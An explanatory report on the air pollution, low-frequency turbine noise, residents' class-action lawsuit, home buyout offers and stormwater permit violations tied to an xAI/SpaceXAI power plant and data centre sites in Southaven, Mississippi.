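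People with lung disease are more sensitive to NO2 and ozone, though these illness rates don't show that the turbines made anyone sick. A residents' coalition counts at least ten schools, three daycares and 27 churches within two miles of the plant. Rozier reported that a resident living within half a mile described breathlessness and asthma flare-ups. Turbine exhaust, smoke, pollen or a combination could cause these symptoms.

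### The company's position and the missing measurements

Mayo told the Permit Board in March that MDEQ and EPA agreed "not a single person around our facilities" would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. MDEQ's Jaricus Whitlock said only that the area would stay within national standards. The modelling he cited covered the 41 permanent turbines, not the temporary ones.

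The company and its critics also define harm differently. MDEQ considers air acceptable if it meets the standard. SELC says no level of fine particles is safe. If that is right, an extra 0.5 micrograms harms some people even where the total stays below the annual standard of 9. Whitlock's modelling and Cork's estimate could therefore both be correct.

The emission tests required by the July 2026 agreed order will do little to settle what the turbines emit, because they cover only the 14 turbines with catalysts. The order doesn't require tests for fine particles or a separate result for formaldehyde. It specifies NO2, although much of a turbine's NOx can leave the stack as NO, so a good tester would measure both. The results may be more useful for estimating emissions from the permanent plant, because 17 of its turbines are the same basic model.

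To measure the temporary fleet's emissions, the company would need continuous NOx and carbon monoxide monitors on the turbines with water injection and hourly records of their fuel use. Stack tests could measure formaldehyde and particles. These data would replace the assumption that every turbine runs all year and show whether the NAACP's totals are too high.

Measuring what residents breathe would take regulatory-grade instruments in Colonial Hills and Whitehaven, and at least one more on the opposite side of the plant. NO2 would be the best pollutant to follow, because fine particles have many other sources. If the turbines have a large effect, NO2 should rise when the wind blows from the plant toward a monitor and fall when the turbines stop. Spring 2027 would be an unusually good time to test this, because 31 temporary turbines must shut down over less than seven weeks. The monitors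 would have to be running by late winter to measure NO2 levels before the shutdowns.

Local death records probably couldn't settle the question, even after many years. More than a million people live in the Memphis area and around 10,000 of them die each year, so three additional deaths would be impossible to detect amid normal year-to-year variation. Hospital visits for asthma are more common and respond faster to pollution, so comparing them across neighborhoods before and after the shutdowns would have a better chance of finding an effect.

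## Noise and construction runoff around the Southaven sites

Noise from the Stanton Road plant has led to a class action against SpaceXAI and to company offers to buy nearby homes. In a separate dispute, Mississippi found that the company had begun building on two other properties without the permits that limit polluted runoff. Neither dispute depends on whether the turbines needed air permits.

### The hum in Colonial Hills

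The nearest homes in the Colonial Hills subdivision are within half a mile of the turbines. The Mississippi Free Press reported that Jason Haley, who has lived there for 20 years, first heard the turbines in August 2025 and thought a neighbor had left a leaf blower running. In January he told the city's aldermen that they sounded "like a jet engine on a runway," according to Desoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. Devan Jenkins, who lives in a nearby neighborhood, described a "deep, constant drone that vibrates in your house" in Mississippi Today's *Public gives resounding ‘no’ to proposed xAI Southaven permit* (2026). Ars Technica reported in *Pops, whines, and roars* that residents' videos also contain sudden booms and squeals.

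On November 12, 2025, a Mississippi Today reporter recorded a loud hum half a mile from the plant. A week later, Mayor Darren Musselwhite told the outlet that this was "mostly temporary construction noise that will go away within days." Mississippi Today reporters could still hear the hum clearly in February, and in August Haley told WPLN News (2026) that nothing had improved.

Haley has measured noise from the 40s to the mid-50s in decibels with his own meter. Those levels are quieter than ordinary conversation and don't threaten hearing, but the World Health Organization's guidelines put moderate annoyance at an average of 50 decibels over a 16-hour day and serious annoyance at 55, according to *Exhibit 12 Attachment G NoiseReport*, a filing with Kentucky's utility regulator. The WHO's nighttime guideline is 45 decibels outside a bedroom. The turbines were running 16 to 24 hours a day in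 January, so their noise probably exceeded that level at Haley's house on many nights. His figures are spot readings from one household, so they are a rough guide at best. Musselwhite, who has also taken readings, agreed that the levels were often "unacceptable."

The WHO guidelines use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which discount low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. A 63-hertz rumble at 75 decibels measures only about 49 dBA, but it passes through walls much more easily than high-pitched sound. Jamie Banks, who runs the advocacy group Quiet Communities, told WPLN News that dBA is "just not sufficient" for judging the effect on a community.

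A March 2026 report by the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates found low-frequency noise 4 to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, Gaffney reports. By the usual rule that a 10-decibel increase doubles loudness, the noise would be 20 to 40 decibels above that background. If the firm meant sound energy instead, the difference would be 6 to 12 decibels, which is still easy to hear.

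Residents reported migraines and ringing ears in CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*. Sleep loss is probably the best-supported of their complaints. Mathias Basner, a sleep researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told WPLN News that noise in his laboratory briefly wakes people and raises their blood pressure and heart rate, though they don't remember it in the morning. Most research on noise and long-term illness concerns roads, railways and airports, which usually have quieter hours, while the Stanton Road plant has few or none.

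### The sound wall

In late November 2025, the company finished a $7 million sound wall along the east side of the plant. Musselwhite said it lowered the noise, but Haley disputes that. Taylor Logsdon, the resident with the home air monitors, told NBC News that neighbors call it "the Temu sound wall," after the discount Chinese retailer.

Low-frequency noise is hard for any wall to stop because its long waves bend over the top. A 63-hertz rumble has a wavelength of about 18 feet, compared with about seven inches for a 2,000-hertz whine, much of which a tall wall can block. Haley also hears a high-pitched whir. Part of that sound may reach him in a straight line above the wall, since his lot is on raised ground and some of the exhaust stacks are about three stories high.

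The wall also leaves the north side open. Krystal and Kenneth Polk live across Stanton Road from that side, in a house her family has owned for three generations. They told the Mississippi Free Press that they had stopped planning its renovation because of the noise.

The wall may have reduced noise more than its critics think, because the company added nine turbines to the existing 18 in the weeks after finishing it. If all 27 were running and equally loud, the new turbines would have raised the noise by almost two decibels and hidden some of the wall's effect. Readings taken at the same houses before and after construction could settle this, but neither side seems to have published any.

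In January Musselwhite also announced a $12.8 million earth bank planted with evergreens, which he said would take two months to finish. By mid-February work had not begun, and engineers were still deciding what kind of barrier to build, according to NBC News. The mayor also said xAI was considering removing some of the louder turbines. Instead, the company brought in 42 more turbines between March and July.

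Noise falls more slowly than the number of turbines, because decibels are logarithmic. Going from 69 turbines to 58, as the company did in August, would lower the level by less than one decibel, which few people would notice. The December shutdowns would bring the total reduction to about two decibels. The reduction would not reach eight decibels, which would make the noise slightly more than half as loud as it was with 69 turbines, until May 2027, when 11 temporary turbines remain. These figures exclude the permanent turbines and are based on all the temporary ones running and being equally loud. Musselwhite says that the permanent turbines will be quieter and enclosed in housings. Haley doubts that the problem will end, since there will be 41 of them.

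### Local rules

City officials told Haley and his neighbors that neither the police nor code enforcement had authority to act on the noise. Southaven's ordinance mainly covers nuisances and sets no decibel limit for homes, according to Local Noise Laws' *Southaven, MS Quiet Hours & Noise Laws* (2026), an unofficial summary. The ordinance forbids loud gatherings that people can plainly hear from 200 feet away. Residents can hear the turbines from more than 2,000 feet away, but an ordinance written for parties and loudspeakers may not apply to a power plant. Residents have asked the city for records of any exemption it gave xAI.

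The city has a financial reason to avoid a confrontation with xAI. Musselwhite expects the company's investment to add $20 million a year by 2028 to the city's budget, now $83 million. He grew up in Colonial Hills and told residents that he would not let a project endanger people's health there. Alderman Charlie Hoots told Strebig in September that he wished Southaven had an ordinance on data centers. Without one, residents who want less noise have to persuade the company or sue it.

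### The residents' lawsuit

Haley, Logsdon and Preston Herrington, who all help run the Safe and Sound Coalition, sued X.AI Corp., SpaceX and MZX Tech in federal court on June 8, 2026. They want to represent more than 10,000 residents of Southaven and neighboring Horn Lake, who they say live with "omnipresent and inescapable" noise (Claims Journal, *Musk’s xAI, Spacex Hit With Class Action Over Data Center ‘Nuisance’*, 2026). In their complaint, they blame both the turbines and the turbines' cooling equipment. Judge Debra Brown is hearing both this case and the NAACP's, SuperTalk reported.

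The residents' lawyers list five legal claims in *Class Action Lawsuit Against xAI, SpaceX, and MZX Tech* (Miner, Barnhill & Galland, 2026). The central one is private nuisance, an unreasonable interference with people's use of their property. The others are public nuisance, negligence, negligence per se (breaking a law meant to protect people like the plaintiffs) and negligent infliction of emotional distress. The residents seek compensation for lost enjoyment, distress and lower property values, and an order to reduce the noise. They also seek punitive damages, which one of their lawyers told the Mississippi Free Press are meant to deter companies from treating other towns the same way.

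A nuisance claim doesn't require a decibel limit, so the lack of one in Southaven's ordinance does not defeat the claim. The class may be harder to defend. Noise from a single site falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a family two miles away would hear far less than Haley does. The companies can argue that 10,000 people with such different exposure don't belong in one case. Brown could respond by limiting the class to the nearest streets.

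Negligence per se looks like the weakest claim if it rests on missing pollution permits, because the laws requiring those permits are not meant to prevent noise. The missing permits could still help the residents as evidence of careless operation. *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker's advice to developers on avoiding such suits, warns that plaintiffs use permit violations and broken promises this way. The November 2025 promise that the noise would end within days, which the mayor attributed to xAI, is an obvious candidate for such evidence.

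The companies deny the claims and have asked Brown to dismiss the case. On August 31 the residents replied that the defendants' arguments about jobs, artificial intelligence and national security were "a sideshow," according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026). Those arguments may matter if Brown considers restricting the turbines, because courts often weigh the harm such an order could do to the public. They are much less relevant to whether the companies owe their neighbors money. No court had ruled on the residents' allegations by late October.

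### Offers for nearby homes

In July, Musselwhite advised unhappy homeowners to "consider selling," CBS News reported. Ireland (2026) reported on September 25, in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue*, that a letter offered to buy homes from residents who agreed not to join the noise lawsuit. Four days later, homeowners near the plant said they had not received any offer and had mixed feelings about selling, according to Daily Memphian's *Southaven homeowners by SpaceXAI power plant haven’t received offer for their land*.

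In October, real estate agents went door to door in Colonial Hills with a letter from MZX Tech offering to buy homes, according to a Guardian investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Offers to Buy Southaven Homes Near Turbine Plant* (2026). In a recording the Guardian heard, one agent told a resident that the target was 418 homes and that 18 owners had agreed to sell. County records showed that MZX Tech had bought five homes since October 9. Royer (2026) had found the first three purchases, along with several acres of land, in *3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*.

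The target of 418 homes comes from an agent's remark, and xAI did not answer the Guardian's questions about it. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center* overstate how far the purchases had progressed. At the area's average price of about $180,000, all 418 homes would cost roughly $75 million, more than ten times as much as the sound wall.

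In its letter, MZX Tech wrote only that it "requires property for its business purposes." The city described the purchases as part of a plan that includes noise mitigation and housing for incoming employees, according to EconoTimes' *MZX Tech Home Offers Tie Southaven Buyouts to Noise-Claim Release* (2026). The same house can't easily serve both purposes, because leaving it empty would put distance between the plant and its neighbors, while an employee living in it would hear the turbines too.

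Sellers must also give up their legal claims over the noise, EconoTimes reported. Without that condition, they could still seek damages for the months they lived beside the turbines, so MZX Tech is paying partly to avoid those claims. Defendants can generally settle with potential class members before a judge approves a class, though a judge can intervene if the offers are misleading or coercive.

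The purchases alone would not end the lawsuit. At a typical two or three people per home, the 418 homes have about 1,000 residents, around a tenth of the proposed class. But these residents probably have some of the strongest claims, because they live closest.

One resident, Gavin Foust, told the Guardian that he would refuse to sell because of the condition, though some of his older neighbors had accepted. Logsdon, who bought her house for $79,000 about 11 years ago and pays around $500 a month on her mortgage, told Gaffney that she didn't think her family could afford to move. Even with an offer at the average price, she might not be able to buy a similar house in a quieter place with payments that low.

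### Construction without stormwater permits

Rain washes loose soil, debris and chemicals off a cleared building site, and storm drains often carry that water to a creek untreated. Federal and state rules therefore require a builder who disturbs an acre or more to get a stormwater permit before starting. The builder must plan and maintain protections such as silt fences, settling ponds and barriers around drains.

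Earlier in 2026, MZX Tech applied for permits of this kind in Southaven. At a meeting on July 15, "it became apparent" to MDEQ that the company had already started work, which affected about 30 acres, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). An inch of rain on that area amounts to about 800,000 gallons of water, though some would soak into the ground. Inspectors visited the next day and confirmed the violations. On August 10 MDEQ sent two notices, one for each property:

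- **The former city training site.** This property borders Horn Lake Creek and is almost certainly the 51 acres at 8425 Tulane Road that Southaven traded to MZX Tech. Inspectors wrote that "no steps have been taken to protect stormwater infrastructure" and found no adequate protection against blowing dust.
- **MACROHARDRR, at 2400 Stateline Road.** Inspectors found "no controls around storm inlets." Construction seemed to have begun around the start of 2026, but the property's last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

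Neither notice concerns the power plant, which has been covered by a construction stormwater permit since October 2025. The company therefore knew of the requirement before it started work at the other sites. At Tulane Road, inspectors found work under way more than six weeks before the city approved the design of the data center there.

The inspectors reported missing protections but did not report any measurements of pollution in Horn Lake Creek. Water samples taken upstream and downstream of the site after heavy rain would have shown whether soil was reaching the creek.

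### How the fines could reach $6.1 million

MDEQ warned that both violations would be subject to the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day construction continued without a permit. On October 22, SpaceX said in a securities filing that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. The company did not explain the figure, and MDEQ declined to confirm it.

At the maximum rate, $6.1 million equals 244 days of violations. Two sites can accumulate penalties at the same time, so this could mean 122 days at each, such as from June 1 to September 30, the end of the quarter that the filing covers. It could also mean an uneven split, such as 200 days at one site and 44 at the other.

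The state could probably seek a higher penalty than this figure. If construction at MACROHARDRR began on January 1 and continued without a permit until the day of the filing, that site alone would account for 295 days and almost $7.4 million. MDEQ may have used a later starting date, or the company may have obtained a permit or stopped work before October.

The number of sites is also uncertain. SpaceX's filing refers to potential violations at three Southaven sites, according to Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations*, but Mississippi Today found only two notices. The third site could be the power plant, where the company might have broken the terms of its existing permit, or another building site. Split evenly among three sites, the penalty would represent about 81 days of violations at each.

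Even the full $6.1 million would do little to deter a company of this size. That is less than Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for four hours of computing in Memphis. An order to stop work until the drains had proper protection would have cost the company more, because it was trying to open new data centers within months.

SpaceX said in the filing that it was cooperating with MDEQ and hoped to resolve everything in "a single agreed order." In such settlements, companies often negotiate a penalty below the maximum. In early November MDEQ still described the matter as pending, and by early December neither side had announced an order.
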